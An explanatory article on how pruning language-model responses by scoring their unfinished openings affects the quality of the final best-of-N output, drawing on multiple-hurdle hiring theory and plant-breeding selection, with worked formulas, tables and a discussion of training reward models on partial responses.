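# How early screening of unfinished responses changes what a language model finally outputs

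## Choosing a response in stages, and the terms borrowed from hiring research

In early screening, a system starts many language model responses to the same prompt, scores them while they are unfinished, drops the low scorers, and picks its output from the few it completes. This saves the computation that finishing the dropped responses would have taken. But a score for part of a response is a noisy guide to the quality of the whole, so the system sometimes drops a response that would have been better than any it kept. Employers face the same problem when they give a large pool of applicants a cheap test and interview only those who pass. Psychologists who study hiring have spent decades working out what employers lose by using such a test, and much of their vocabulary also applies to early screening.

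### Why one prompt has many possible answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the system draws one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Generation stops when the system draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

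Because the draw is random, the same prompt gives different responses on different runs. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a small difference in the first sentence can make two candidates quite different by the end. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so the candidates are nearly identical and there is little to choose between them. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range for rejection sampling, a training method that generates and ranks responses in the same way.

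### Reward models and process reward models

To rank candidates, a system needs a number for each. The usual source is a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a human (or sometimes another model) preferred. In the standard version the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

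P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the judge prefers A, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the absolute level of a score means very little. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) conclude in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that raw scores are not comparable across prompts. A response that scores 4 may be the best for one prompt, while a response with the same score may be poor for another.

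An ordinary reward model gives one score, at the last token, while a process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, which makes it an obvious candidate for judging unfinished work. In Lambert's account, the training labels mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a correct step need not put the model on the right path. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the steps so far. The second definition is the relevant one for deciding whether to keep an unfinished response, because four valid algebraic steps in a useless direction would earn top scores under the first definition and low scores under the second.

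### Full best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model when answering. The system independently generates N complete responses, scores each one with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. This does not change the language model. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

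Best-of-N sampling requires a model to generate N responses instead of one. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) gives 4 to 128 as the practical range for N. It adds that matching the best training methods may take an N of 1,000 to 60,000, which would occupy dozens or hundreds of processors. Waiting time grows more slowly than computation because the N responses can be generated in parallel. It still grows because, as Jacobson and colleagues point out, a batch finishes only when its longest response does, and some responses have to queue when the server is full.

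Adding candidates brings rapidly diminishing returns. If the N candidates are independent draws and ties are negligible, the winner's expected position among all the responses the model could give is N/(N + 1). That is the 80th percentile for 4 candidates, the 94th for 16 and between the 98th and 99th for 64. These percentiles are based on the reward model's score, which can be wrong. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), warns that a larger N makes it easier to find responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

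### One prompt through a staged system

Suppose responses to a prompt run to about 400 tokens. A staged system starts 64 responses and pauses each one at 100 tokens. A reward model scores these openings, and the system keeps the 16 with the highest scores and drops the other 48. It then completes the 16 it kept, scores them again, and returns the best.

The language model has now generated 6,400 tokens before the cut and 4,800 after it, for a total of 11,200, compared with 25,600 for full best-of-64. Leaving aside the computation used for scoring, finishing 28 candidates would take the same number of tokens. The fair comparison is therefore with full best-of-28, which the staged system has to outperform even though it sometimes drops the best of its 64 candidates.

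Sun and colleagues give an example in which early scores matched the final ranking. They asked a model how to hack into someone's bank account. One response opened by telling the user never to do this, and another began to describe how hackers usually start. The reward model gave the two openings 2.92 and −1.88, and the finished responses 8.19 and −0.50. For a sample of 1,000 responses scored at 256 tokens, they calculated that an ideal rejection threshold would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and returned the same output. That threshold is the early score of the response that turns out best, so finding it in practice would require finishing all 1,000.

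Staged selection is also used outside chatbots. *SDR* (2026), a method for writing radiology reports, generates the opening sentence of every candidate report, then prunes half of the candidates using a score based on distance from the reports in the training data. Pruning early does not always save tokens. In one test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), keeping two of six answers after 80 tokens would have used 868 tokens per question, compared with 814 for finishing three answers.

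### Multiple-hurdle hiring

In a multiple-hurdle selection system, an applicant moves to the next stage only after passing the current one. Mendoza, Bard and colleagues (2004), in *Criterion-Related Validity in Multiple-Hurdle Designs*, say that most such systems have no more than three or four hurdles. Their example is the US Transportation Security Administration, which had to hire a national workforce of airport screeners in 2002. An online application checked minimum qualifications. Eligible applicants then took a computerised test battery, which 48% passed. Those who passed went on to a structured interview, a physical abilities test and a medical evaluation, with a pass rate of 86%. Successful applicants then received a job offer, conditional on a background check.

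The agency screened in stages because it had too many applicants to interview them all and test how well each one lifted luggage. By November 2002, according to SIOP (2003), the professional society for industrial and organisational psychology, it had processed over 1.8 million applications, tested about 340,000 people and hired about 50,000, with another 50,000 ready to hire. The computerised test battery took three and a half hours.

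De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2006) acknowledge in *Predicting adverse impact and mean criterion performance in multistage selection* that selecting in stages is a compromise. An employer who cared only about accuracy would give every test to every applicant. Cost and logistics usually rule that out, so employers give the cheap tests first and the expensive ones only to the applicants who remain. Finishing and scoring all 64 candidate responses is the language-model equivalent of giving every applicant every test.

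The notation also comes from hiring research. Mendoza and colleagues use Z for the measure used in the first round of selection, X for the measure used in the next, and Y for job performance. If the test battery is Z and the interview stage is X, the terms correspond as follows.

| Hiring | Airport screeners | Staged generation |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A person who takes the battery | Candidate: one of the responses started for a prompt |
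| First predictor (Z) | Result on the test battery | Early score: the score of an unfinished candidate |
| Later predictor (X) | Result of the interview and the physical and medical checks | Final score: the score of a finished candidate, which picks the output |
| Criterion (Y) | Performance as a screener | True quality of the finished response |
| Hurdle | The pass mark on the battery | Cut: the point where the lowest scorers drop out |
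| Retention rate | 48% after the battery, 41% after the interview stage | 25% after the cut from 64 to 16 |
| Validity | Correlation of a test with job performance, across applicants | Correlation of a score with true quality, across candidates for one prompt |

Retention rate is easy to confuse with selection rate. De Corte and colleagues define the retention rate as the share of the original pool still present after a stage, and the selection rate as the share of those entering a stage who pass it. In their example, 60% of applicants survive the first stage, half of those survive the second, and a third of those remaining receive an offer. The selection rates are 60%, 50% and 33%, while the retention rates are 60%, 30% and 10%. The 86% for the airport interview is a selection rate. Multiplying it by the 48% from the stage before gives a retention rate of 41%. A staged system that made a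 second cut, from 16 candidates to 4, would have a selection rate of 25% at both cuts and a retention rate of about 6% after the second.

Validity is defined "for one prompt" because prompts vary in difficulty. Every candidate does well on an easy prompt and badly on a hard one, so a score that measured only the prompt's difficulty would correlate well with quality across mixed prompts. That score would be useless for choosing among 64 answers to the same prompt.

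### What counts as quality

Alignment quality here means true quality, Y, judged independently of the scores used to select the response. The judgment might come from a careful human reader who has not seen the scores, or from checking the answer against a known solution. A high final score is not evidence of alignment quality, because the system chose the response for that score. Part of the score reflects merit and part reflects the reward model's error, so picking the highest score selects for errors that happen to raise it as well as for merit.

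Hiring research has the same rule for its criterion, the outside standard against which it checks a test. A supervisor who learns that a new employee got a top score on a reasoning test may rate that person's decisions more generously because of it. The test then appears to predict performance when it has partly caused the rating. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) calls this criterion contamination. US federal guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), ask for safeguards that keep selection scores out of any judgement of employees that will serve as a criterion. (The agency responsible listed the guidelines for repeal in July 2026, a plan and not yet a change in the law, as National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains.)

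With language models, it is easy to introduce this contamination without noticing. A team that screens with one reward model and then reports the average score from that same model has reported X as if it were Y. Sun and colleagues' main result is that full best-of-N needs 16 to 32 processors to reach the reward their method gets on one, which is a result about X. They also had GPT-4-Turbo compare the outputs. This comes closer to measuring Y, but GPT-4-Turbo may share some of the reward model's blind spots if it judges by similar preferences.

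An independent standard can still leave out something that matters. SIOP calls this criterion deficiency and usually advises measuring several criteria. For example, a check of the final number in a mathematics answer is an independent standard, but it doesn't test whether the explanation would mislead a student.

### Two differences from hiring

An employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. In the designs that Mendoza and colleagues describe, performance data usually arrive 6 to 12 months after selection, and only for the people who got the job. A language model system can save the opening of a rejected response, finish it later and give it to a judge, so an auditor can get evidence that hiring researchers have to infer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* finished six answers to each of 180 logic questions, and only then checked which two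 the early score would have kept. A small limitation is that a response dropped halfway has many possible endings, and finishing it once shows only one of them.

The other difference works against the language model, because an applicant is a complete person at every test, while an unfinished response is only part of what will be judged. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) argues that the right score for an opening is the average final score over all the ways the response might continue. That average depends on which model continues it. The same 100 tokens should get a higher score if a strong model will write the remaining 300.

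Standard reward models learn only from the last token of finished responses, so their training doesn't prepare them to judge unfinished ones. When Nikulkov showed seven of them the first halves of paired responses, five picked the better response about half the time, and the other two did so 60% of the time. This is compatible with the substantial correlation that Sun and colleagues found between early and final scores, because they compared a reward model's early scores with its own later ones, while Nikulkov compared reward models' choices with recorded preferences.

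Even an ideal early score has limited validity, because some of the tokens that determine a response's quality have not been generated yet. Suppose everything knowable from the first quarter of each candidate explains 36% of the variance in true quality among the finished candidates. Then no score computed at that point can have a validity above 0.6, the square root of 0.36.

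## Estimating in advance what an early cut will cost

Before building a staged system, a team can estimate how much an early cut will worsen the final output. It needs to know how many candidates it will have at each stage and three correlations across the candidates for one prompt: early score with final score, ρ(Z,X); early score with true quality, ρ(Z,Y); and final score with true quality, ρ(X,Y). It can estimate ρ(Z,X) from a modest pilot in which it finishes every candidate and scores each one both early and late. The other two also require someone to judge the finished responses.

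### A model with three variables

The standard model puts Z, X and Y on the same scale by subtracting the candidates' average for each prompt and dividing by their standard deviation, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average candidate. It then assumes the three variables are jointly normal, meaning that each of them, and every weighted sum of them, follows a bell curve.

Under joint normality, the expected value of each variable is a linear function of any other. A candidate with early score Z has an expected final score of ρ(Z,X) × Z, and final scores scatter around that value with a variance of 1 − ρ(Z,X)². If the correlation is 0.6, candidates one standard deviation above average at the cut will finish 0.6 standard deviations above average on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Joint normality also implies that the scatter is equally wide for strong and weak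 candidates, which simplifies the mathematics but is often untrue of real scores.

Much of this theory comes from plant breeding, where the candidates are crop varieties and the tests are field trials. In *The Efficiency and Robustness of Screening Procedures*, Young (1968) studied how breeders should narrow a large collection of varieties over several seasons. Young cites a 1951 paper by the statistician William Cochran on selecting by an index, a weighted combination of several measurements. Psychologists arrived at similar formulas for hiring about the same time, and De Corte and colleagues trace the single-stage version to a 1949 paper by Hubert Brogden.

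### The gain from a single selection

Suppose a system selects once, using one score. Because expected quality rises in a straight line with the score, the average quality of the selected candidates is the score's validity multiplied by their average score:

gain in Y = validity × i

The selection intensity i is the average standardised score of the candidates the system keeps. When it keeps the top share p of a very large pool, i = φ(a)/p, where a is the cutoff score and φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a. For the top quarter, a = 0.674, φ(a) = 0.318 and i = 1.27.

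When the system picks a single winner from N candidates, the intensity is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution. This has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a table computed by numerical integration. The expected maximum is 1.77 for 16 draws, 2.01 for 28 and 2.34 for 64. For larger pools, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which covers N from 2 to 100 million. It matches these three values to two decimal places.

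If the final score has a validity of 0.5, full best-of-64 returns a response whose true quality is 0.5 × 2.34 = 1.17 standard deviations above that of a random candidate. With a perfect final score, the gain would be 2.34. Doubling the number of candidates to 128 raises the intensity to about 2.59, an 11% increase. Raising the validity from 0.50 to 0.55 would help nearly as much, without generating any more text.

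### What a cut does to the survivors

A cut on Z also changes the distribution of X, because the two scores are correlated. If the system keeps every candidate with an early score above a, the survivors' final scores have

mean = ρ(Z,X) × i

variance = 1 − ρ(Z,X)² × i × (i − a)

For the top quarter, i × (i − a) is 1.27 × (1.27 − 0.67), or about 0.76. With a correlation of 0.6, the survivors' final scores have an average of 0.76 and a variance of 0.73, or a standard deviation of 0.85. With a correlation of 0.3, the average is 0.38 and the standard deviation is 0.97, almost as large as before the cut.

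The early cut raises the average quality of the surviving responses but also makes them more alike. This loss of variety matters because best-of-N sampling can select an outstanding response at the final scoring only if some survivors are much better than the rest.

### The 64-to-16 example

The staged system described earlier starts 64 candidates, keeps 16 after a quarter of their length, and returns the one with the highest final score. A quick estimate of that score is the survivors' average plus 1.77 of their standard deviations, since 1.77 is the expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws. If early and final scores have a correlation of 0.6, the survivors' average is 0.76 and their standard deviation is 0.85, so the estimate is 0.76 + 1.77 × 0.85, or about 2.27.

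| Correlation of early and final score | Expected final score of the output | Share of the full best-of-64 gain | Chance that the best candidate survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 2.09 | 89% | 51% |
| 0.6 | 2.27 | 97% | 81% |

"Best candidate" here means the one that full best-of-64 would have returned. At a correlation of 0.6, the cut drops it about one time in five, but the average loss is only 0.07 standard deviations. When the best candidate is dropped, another good one usually takes its place, and the output is a little over a third of a standard deviation worse on average. At a correlation of 0.3, the system loses its best candidate about half the time but still keeps almost nine-tenths of the gain. An auditor who counts how often the best response disappears will therefore be alarmed but learn little about the typical damage.

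The survival rates come from the same model. The best of 64 candidates has a final score of about 2.34, so at a correlation of 0.6 its expected early score is 0.6 × 2.34, or 1.41. That is 0.74 above the cutoff of about 0.67, but the early score can easily be off by 0.8. With random variation in the cutoff and in the best candidate's final score included, its chance of survival is about 81%.

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) bounds the chance of dropping the best candidate and shows that this chance falls exponentially once the expected gap in early scores is large compared with the noise. The result holds for sub-Gaussian noise, whose extreme values are no more common than those of a suitably scaled normal variable. For two candidates whose expected early scores differ by Δ, each with independent noise of scale σ, a standard bound on the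 chance that the worse one scores higher is e^(−Δ²/4σ²). When the gap is four times the noise, the bound is below 2%. In the 64-to-16 example at a correlation of 0.6, the gap of 0.74 is smaller than the noise of 0.8, which is too small for the exponential fall to have much effect. At a correlation of 0.9, the gap would be more than three times the noise, and the best candidate would survive about 99% of the time.

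All these figures are approximations. The quick estimate treats the 64 candidates as an infinite pool, which makes the cut look slightly more effective than it is. The top 16 of 64 have an average early score of 1.25, not 1.27. Young reports that another statistician, Finney, found the same bias in 1966 in formulas for infinite populations, although they were otherwise a good guide to finite ones. The estimate also treats the survivors' final scores as normal, when they have a slightly longer upper tail, and this makes the cut look worse than it is. The two errors nearly cancel at correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, where numerical integration changes each figure by about 0.01 or less. The estimate fails when the correlation is close to 1. If the early and final scores were identical, the cut could not lose anything and the correct figure would be 2.34, but the estimate gives 2.14.

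### Comparing at equal cost

For the same number of generated tokens, the alternative to the staged system is full best-of-28, which has an expected final score of 2.01.

At a correlation of 0.6, the staged system comfortably beats this, scoring 2.27. At a correlation of zero, it scores 1.77, because it drops 48 candidates at random and picks the best of the remaining 16. The tokens spent on those 48 openings could have produced 12 more complete responses. The break-even correlation is roughly 0.22, which is low. Sun and colleagues found a positive correlation between early and final rewards within single prompts, but even if the average correlation exceeds 0.22, it may be lower for some kinds of prompt.

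The break-even figure doesn't include the compute used for scoring. The staged system scores 64 openings and then 16 finished responses, while best-of-28 scores 28 finished responses. If the reward model is large compared with the language model, the staged system can process fewer candidates with the same total compute, and the correlation has to be higher for the early cut to be worthwhile.

### The general calculation

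A system with several cuts, or with a different combination of scores at each cut, needs a more general method. De Corte and colleagues published a four-step method for hiring in 2006. It calculates the average job performance of the people who pass each stage.

1. Calculate the correlations among the scores actually used at each stage. If a stage uses a weighted combination of scores, its correlations follow from those of its components.
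2. Find the cutoffs. The planned retention rates determine them, and the calculation solves for them in order, because the cutoff at the second stage depends on who passed the first.
3. Calculate what share of each group of applicants passes every cutoff so far. De Corte and colleagues included this step so that employers could predict differences in hiring rates between groups. With a single group, the shares are just the planned retention rates.
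4. Calculate the average scores of the survivors, then combine them with regression weights to get the survivors' average quality. Regression weights are the weights that predict quality best from all the scores together.

With two stages and a single group of candidates, the method reduces to a formula that fits on a few lines. Let a be the cutoff on Z and b the cutoff on X, write ρ for ρ(Z,X), and let Q(t) be the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Then the average quality of those who pass both cuts is

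[ρ(Z,Y) φ(a) Q(u) + ρ(X,Y) φ(b) Q(v)] / P(Z > a and X > b)

where u = (b − ρa)/√(1 − ρ²) and v = (a − ρb)/√(1 − ρ²).

The first term in the numerator is the contribution of the cut on Z, and the second is that of the cut on X. Each depends on the validity of the score being cut and on how many candidates near that score's cutoff also pass the other cutoff.

De Corte and colleagues worked through a three-stage example with realistic data from hiring research. Applicants first complete a questionnaire about their background, then tests of cognitive ability and conscientiousness, and finally a structured interview. With retention rates of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average job performance of those remaining after each stage is 0.22, 0.49 and 0.80 standard deviations above the applicants' average. Multiplying the questionnaire's validity (0.33) by the intensity for keeping the top 60% (0.64) gives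 0.21 for the first stage. This differs slightly from their 0.22 because their calculation allows for groups with different averages.

The formula is less suitable for the last step of best-of-N, which selects one response. Treating "best of 64" as "the top 1/64 of an infinite pool" gives an intensity of 2.51, when the correct figure is 2.34. The expected maximum, or a simulation of the whole procedure, works better for this step. The simulation draws 64 sets of Z, X and Y with the right correlations, applies the cut, records the Y of the winner, and repeats this many thousands of times. De Corte and colleagues preferred their formula to simulation because it was much faster and gave the same answer every time. Speed matters less now, but repeatability is still useful when the differences are small.

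For example, the tutorial *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, from the R package personnelSelectionUtility, compares two ways of hiring 100 people from 500 applicants. In the first, every applicant takes four tests and the employer ranks the applicants by total score. In the second, a quarter of the applicants pass three cheap tests, and 80% of those then pass an interview. The reported gain in job performance is 0.586 standard deviations for the first method and 0.570 for the second, while the cost falls from 500,000 to 162,500.

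In the tutorial's comparison, the staged procedure costs a third as much and loses only 3% of the gain. But the staged figure comes from a simulation with only 1,000 successful applicants, so its standard error is about 0.03, nearly twice the difference between the procedures. With the same correlations, the two-stage formula gives a gain of about 0.54 for the staged procedure, which is a loss of 8%. The saving may still justify that loss. For real decisions, the tutorial recommends simulating at least 50,000 applicants, ten times as many as in its example.

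The correlations used in the calculation are also uncertain. To account for this, De Corte and colleagues repeated their calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the correlations from a plausible range. One three-stage procedure had an average gain of 0.53, with the middle 90% of its results between 0.43 and 0.63. Comparisons between procedures were much more stable. A procedure that was better by only 0.026 on average still had the higher gain in 89% of the draws, because an error in a correlation tends to shift the gains of both procedures in the same direction. A team with rough estimates can therefore be more confident in its ranking of possible cuts than in the predicted loss from any one of them.

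### When a cut can raise true quality

So far, the calculation for the 64-to-16 example has covered only the final score, X. The staged system can never beat full best-of-64 on X, because full best-of-64 by definition returns the candidate with the highest X. This limit does not apply to true quality.

Suppose that when two finished responses have the same final score X, knowing which had the higher early score Z doesn't help predict which is better. In the normal model, this happens when ρ(Z,Y) = ρ(Z,X) × ρ(X,Y). Expected quality Y then depends only on X, so an early cut can only lower the winner's expected Y, in proportion to the drop in its expected X.

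When the same reward model provides both scores, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the early score adds no information about true quality beyond the final score. The final score already takes the opening into account, along with everything that follows, so the earlier score of the opening alone may add little. A different early scorer could detect a problem that the final reward model misses, such as an unsafe plan that later paragraphs describe in more polite language. The early score would then add information, and the cut could remove responses that have high final scores but low true quality.

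Suppose the correlation between the two scores is 0.6 and the final score has a validity of 0.5. Full best-of-64 then gains 1.17 in true quality, and full best-of-28 gains 1.01. The staged system's gain depends on the early score's validity.

| Validity of the early score | What the early score adds beyond the final score | Gain in true quality, 64 to 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Misleading: for a given X, a higher Z means lower quality | 1.09 |
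| 0.30 | Nothing | 1.14 |
| 0.45 | Useful information | 1.18 |

If the early score has a validity of 0.45, the staged system does very slightly better than finishing all 64 candidates, while generating less than half as much text. The two approaches break even at a validity of about 0.41. So the cut can raise true quality, but in this example the early score has to be over four-fifths as valid as the final one, which is a demanding requirement for a score based on only a quarter of the response.

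The row for 0.15 describes an early score that agrees with the final score more than its validity justifies. This can happen when the two scores share errors, for instance when confident openings inflate both. A team that measures only the correlation between Z and X cannot tell the three rows apart, because in all of them that correlation is 0.6 and the predicted final score of the output is 2.27.

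### Using the early score again in the final choice

After the cut, a system can choose among the survivors by the later score X alone or by both scores. De Corte and colleagues list this choice among the main design decisions in staged hiring. If the early score adds information to X, ignoring it at the end makes the final choice worse, and this loss can be larger than the loss from the cut.

The best combination weights each score by its regression weight. For Z this is [ρ(Z,Y) − ρ(Z,X) ρ(X,Y)] / [1 − ρ(Z,X)²], and for X it is the same expression with Z and X exchanged. When Z adds nothing beyond X, its weight is zero. In the example with an early-score validity of 0.45, the weights are 0.23 for Z and 0.36 for X. Choosing among the 16 survivors by this combination raises the gain in true quality from 1.18 to about 1.25, nearly the same as choosing among all 64 finished candidates by the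 combination. This requires no further scoring, because the early score has already been computed.

Young examined the same question for crop trials and found that carrying earlier results forward usually helped very little. In a two-stage programme that kept 1% of varieties, with moderate measurement error, it raised the gain by only 0.2%. This was because the breeder used the same amount of land at each stage. With a tenth as many varieties left, the second trial measured each one ten times as precisely, so the first trial's results added little. The benefit was larger when selection was gentler and errors were greater: in a programme that kept a tenth of the varieties, it was 2.3% with two stages and 5.1% with three.

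Early results became much more valuable once Young allowed for good and bad seasons. A variety may do well one year because the weather suits it, and planting more of it that year will not average out that effect. When this seasonal error was very large, an equal-weighted average of three years gave gains 7% to 12% higher than the last year alone. A reward model's error resembles the seasonal kind. If the model overrates a certain style, giving it more text in that style will not correct the error. A second scorer with different faults is like a second season, so keeping the early score should help most when such a scorer is used.

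The weights matter, however, and simply adding the two scores together, as many teams would be tempted to do, can go wrong. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (Sackett, Dahlke, Shewach and Kuncel, 2017) points out that most research on adding a second test assumes regression weights, while employers often use equal weights or hurdles. With either of these, the benefit of the second test can disappear, and the result can even have lower validity than the first test alone.

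With equal weights, the sum of two standardised scores has a validity of [ρ(Z,Y) + ρ(X,Y)] / √(2 + 2ρ(Z,X)), where Z is the early score and X the final score. If the final score has a validity of 0.5 and the two scores correlate at 0.6, adding an early score with a validity of 0.3 gives 0.45, which is worse than using the final score alone. Adding one with a validity of 0.45 gives 0.53, almost as good as the best possible weights. The early score needs a validity above 0.39 to improve the result. If the two scores were uncorrelated, that threshold would fall to 0.21. *Understanding how and why adding valid predictors can decrease*, a later generalisation of this work, concludes that the effect of adding a score depends on the balance between the scores' validity and their correlation with each other.

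A hurdle can do similar damage even when its score has real validity. In the table above, an early score with a validity of 0.30 would be useful if it were the only score available. But using it as a cut before a better score that it overlaps with lowers the gain from 1.17 to 1.14. The justification for such a cut is the computation it saves.

### Does the order of the scores matter?

De Corte and colleagues also used their method to study the order of tests. They imagined hiring 200 of 1,000 applicants using a cognitive ability test costing $35 per person and a structured interview costing $100, each with a validity of 0.30 for predicting how well people do the tasks in their job. When the same share of entrants passed each stage, giving the test first cost about $80,000 and led to an average performance of 0.525, while giving the interview first cost about $116,000 and led to 0.528. Across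 eleven such pairs of procedures, some with a third test, reversing the order never changed average performance by more than 0.012.

A team with two reward models can choose which one scores the openings, although openings must still be scored before finished responses. The hiring result suggests using the model that is cheaper to run first, provided that it is as valid on openings as the other model. This needs checking, because a reward model's validity on finished responses poorly predicts its validity on openings.

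How strictly the employer used each test mattered more than the order of the tests. The third test, of conscientiousness, had a validity of only 0.18. When 80% of entrants passed it and 50% passed each of the other two, average performance was 0.532. When it became the strictest test, with 41% passing it and 70% passing each of the others, average performance fell to 0.468, although the same number of people were hired. Screening unfinished responses lowers quality in the same way when it makes a severe cut on a weak early score and then a mild choice among the responses that remain.

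De Corte and colleagues looked for more general rules and mostly failed to find them. They found a rule for which of two equally valid tests should come first to reduce group differences in hiring, but even that depended on how strongly the tests were correlated. They recommend calculating the results for each proposed procedure, which takes little work once the correlations are available.

### When the scores are not normal

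According to Young, Cochran warned in 1951 that a distribution can look normal in the middle but have quite different tails. Best-of-N sampling takes its output from the upper tail, so a good fit for typical candidates is weak evidence of a good fit there.

Young tested how much the shape of the distribution of true yields matters by replacing the normal distribution with many others. For a two-stage programme keeping 1% of varieties, the gain was 1.85 standard deviations with a short-tailed distribution, 2.35 with a normal one and 2.83 with a long-tailed one. The gain from perfect selection changed in a similar way, so recovery, which is the gain over random choice as a share of the gain from perfect selection, varied less, at 85%, 88% and 92%. Predictions of recovery are therefore less sensitive to the shape of the distribution than predictions of the gain itself, at least for distributions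 with a single smooth peak.

Young found an exception when quality was right-or-wrong, with 1% of varieties good and the rest worthless, and the breeder wanted to keep 1%. The recovery of the best two-stage programme fell from 93% to 46% when the variance of the measurement error quadrupled. The usual plan of being equally strict at both stages was also no longer nearly optimal. In one case, keeping more varieties at the first stage and measuring them more carefully raised the gain by 19%.

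Mathematics answers are right or wrong in this way, and how much a cut hurts depends heavily on the difficulty of the prompt. In the worst case, the early score is useless and the cut from 64 responses to 16 is random. If half of all responses are correct, at least one correct answer will almost certainly remain. If 10% are correct, the chance of having a correct answer to choose from falls from 99.9% to 81%. If 1% are correct, it falls from 47% to 15%. Full best-of-28 would have had a 95% chance on the 10% prompt and a 25% chance on the 1% prompt. An average over many prompts could hide these drops, because the cut makes almost no difference on easy or impossible prompts.

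The same correlation can also lead to a larger loss than the normal model predicts. Suppose that half of the candidates for a prompt misunderstand the question in their first sentence, and that the early score identifies these perfectly but gives no other information about the final score. Suppose also that the two groups' average final scores are 0.6 above and 0.6 below the overall average, with normal variation within each group. The correlation between early and final scores is then 0.6, as in the main example. The system keeps 16 of the roughly 32 candidates that understood the question, but it picks those 16 at random. Its output has an expected final score of 2.01, compared with 2.26 for finishing all 64, so the loss is 0.25 where the normal model predicts 0.07. Full best-of-28, which uses the same amount of compute, would reach 1.96, so the early cut has almost no advantage over it.

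An early score that is good at detecting very bad responses will tend to correlate respectably with the final score across all the candidates, but very little across the best ones. A scatter plot of early against final scores from the pilot would show this as two separate clouds, with no slope inside the upper one. A gentler cut that keeps 32 of the 64 candidates would avoid most of the loss, because it would remove the misunderstandings and leave nearly all the good responses for the final score to rank.

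In all of Young's variations, the measurement errors were normally distributed. Reward models can make much larger errors than a normal distribution would predict, for example on an unusual string of text that resembles nothing in the training data. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses an extreme case, in which a score is the sum of true value and an independent error, and the error has a heavy tail, so that very large errors are far more common than very large true values. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. The paper proves that as the required score rises without limit, the average true value of the candidates that reach it falls back to the average of the whole population, because the highest scores come almost entirely from errors.

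The theorem concerns a limit, so it can't be used to work out how bad the problem is with 64 candidates. It does show that the simple formula, validity × intensity, can't be used to extrapolate to very large pools. In the normal model, each additional candidate raises the expected quality of the output a little, however many there are already. But when errors in the final score are heavy-tailed, a validity of 0.5 measured across ordinary candidates may be almost useless for predicting the quality of the highest-scoring one.

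## Choosing a score for unfinished responses

The formulas in the previous section take the early score's correlations as given, but those correlations depend on which score a team chooses. Running the final reward model on the unfinished text needs no new training, but a reward model that ranks finished responses well may rank their openings no better than chance.

### Why a reward model can fail on half a response

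Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can minimise the standard loss on finished responses while assigning any value to unfinished ones (Theorem 1). The loss includes only the score at the last token of each finished response, so two models that give finished responses the same scores have the same loss, even if they score every unfinished response differently.

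Their example is a reward model that gives the correct score at the last token and zero at every token before it. This model is consistent with all the training data. In the 64-to-16 system, it would give all 64 openings the same score, so the system would keep 16 at random and lose a quarter of the gain from full best-of-64.

The theorem shows that a reward model's scores for unfinished responses can be arbitrary, but real reward models usually do better. Rashid and colleagues also tested a method that uses an ordinary reward model to steer a language model token by token as it summarises Reddit posts. The summaries' average reward, measured by a separate reward model, rose from −0.11 to 1.57, an improvement that completely arbitrary early scores could not have produced.

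Still, the scores can be very erratic. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tracked a reward model's score sentence by sentence. In one response about statistical variance, a sentence announcing a formula lowered the score by 6.13, and the line that began to define the formula's symbols raised it by 4.12. If the reported changes add up from zero, the score was 6.2 just before the announcement and 0.1 just after. The score may have dropped because the announcement ended in a colon, which would be a bad place for a finished response to stop, although in another response the word "Example", also followed by a colon, raised the score by 3.05.

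Qiu and colleagues then compared many responses to one prompt, each up to 192 tokens long. They found almost no correlation between the reward model's score at a third of the length and its score at the end. Taking the early score at the preceding natural break in the text helped only slightly. The test used only one prompt and one reward model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does compare candidates for the same prompt, as a staged system must.

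### Training a reward model on openings

Rashid and colleagues propose fixing this by including openings in the training data. They cut both responses in a preference pair to the same length and assume that the preferred response also has the better opening. This assumption will often be wrong for an individual pair, since a good response can start badly, but the mistakes average out over many pairs. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the gap between two openings' scores gives the probability that the response with the first opening will be the preferred one.

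In a test where both methods always took the highest-scoring next token, training on openings raised the average reward of summaries from 1.57 to 2.06. It made no difference on a dialogue task, where both methods averaged −0.97.

Nikulkov instead trains the reward model to give each opening its expected final score. The method, temporally coherent reward modelling, keeps the standard loss and adds two penalties. If r_k is the model's score after k tokens and r_K is its score at the end, the penalties are

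lookahead = sum over k of (r_k − r_K)²

smoothness = sum over k of (r_k − r_(k+1))²

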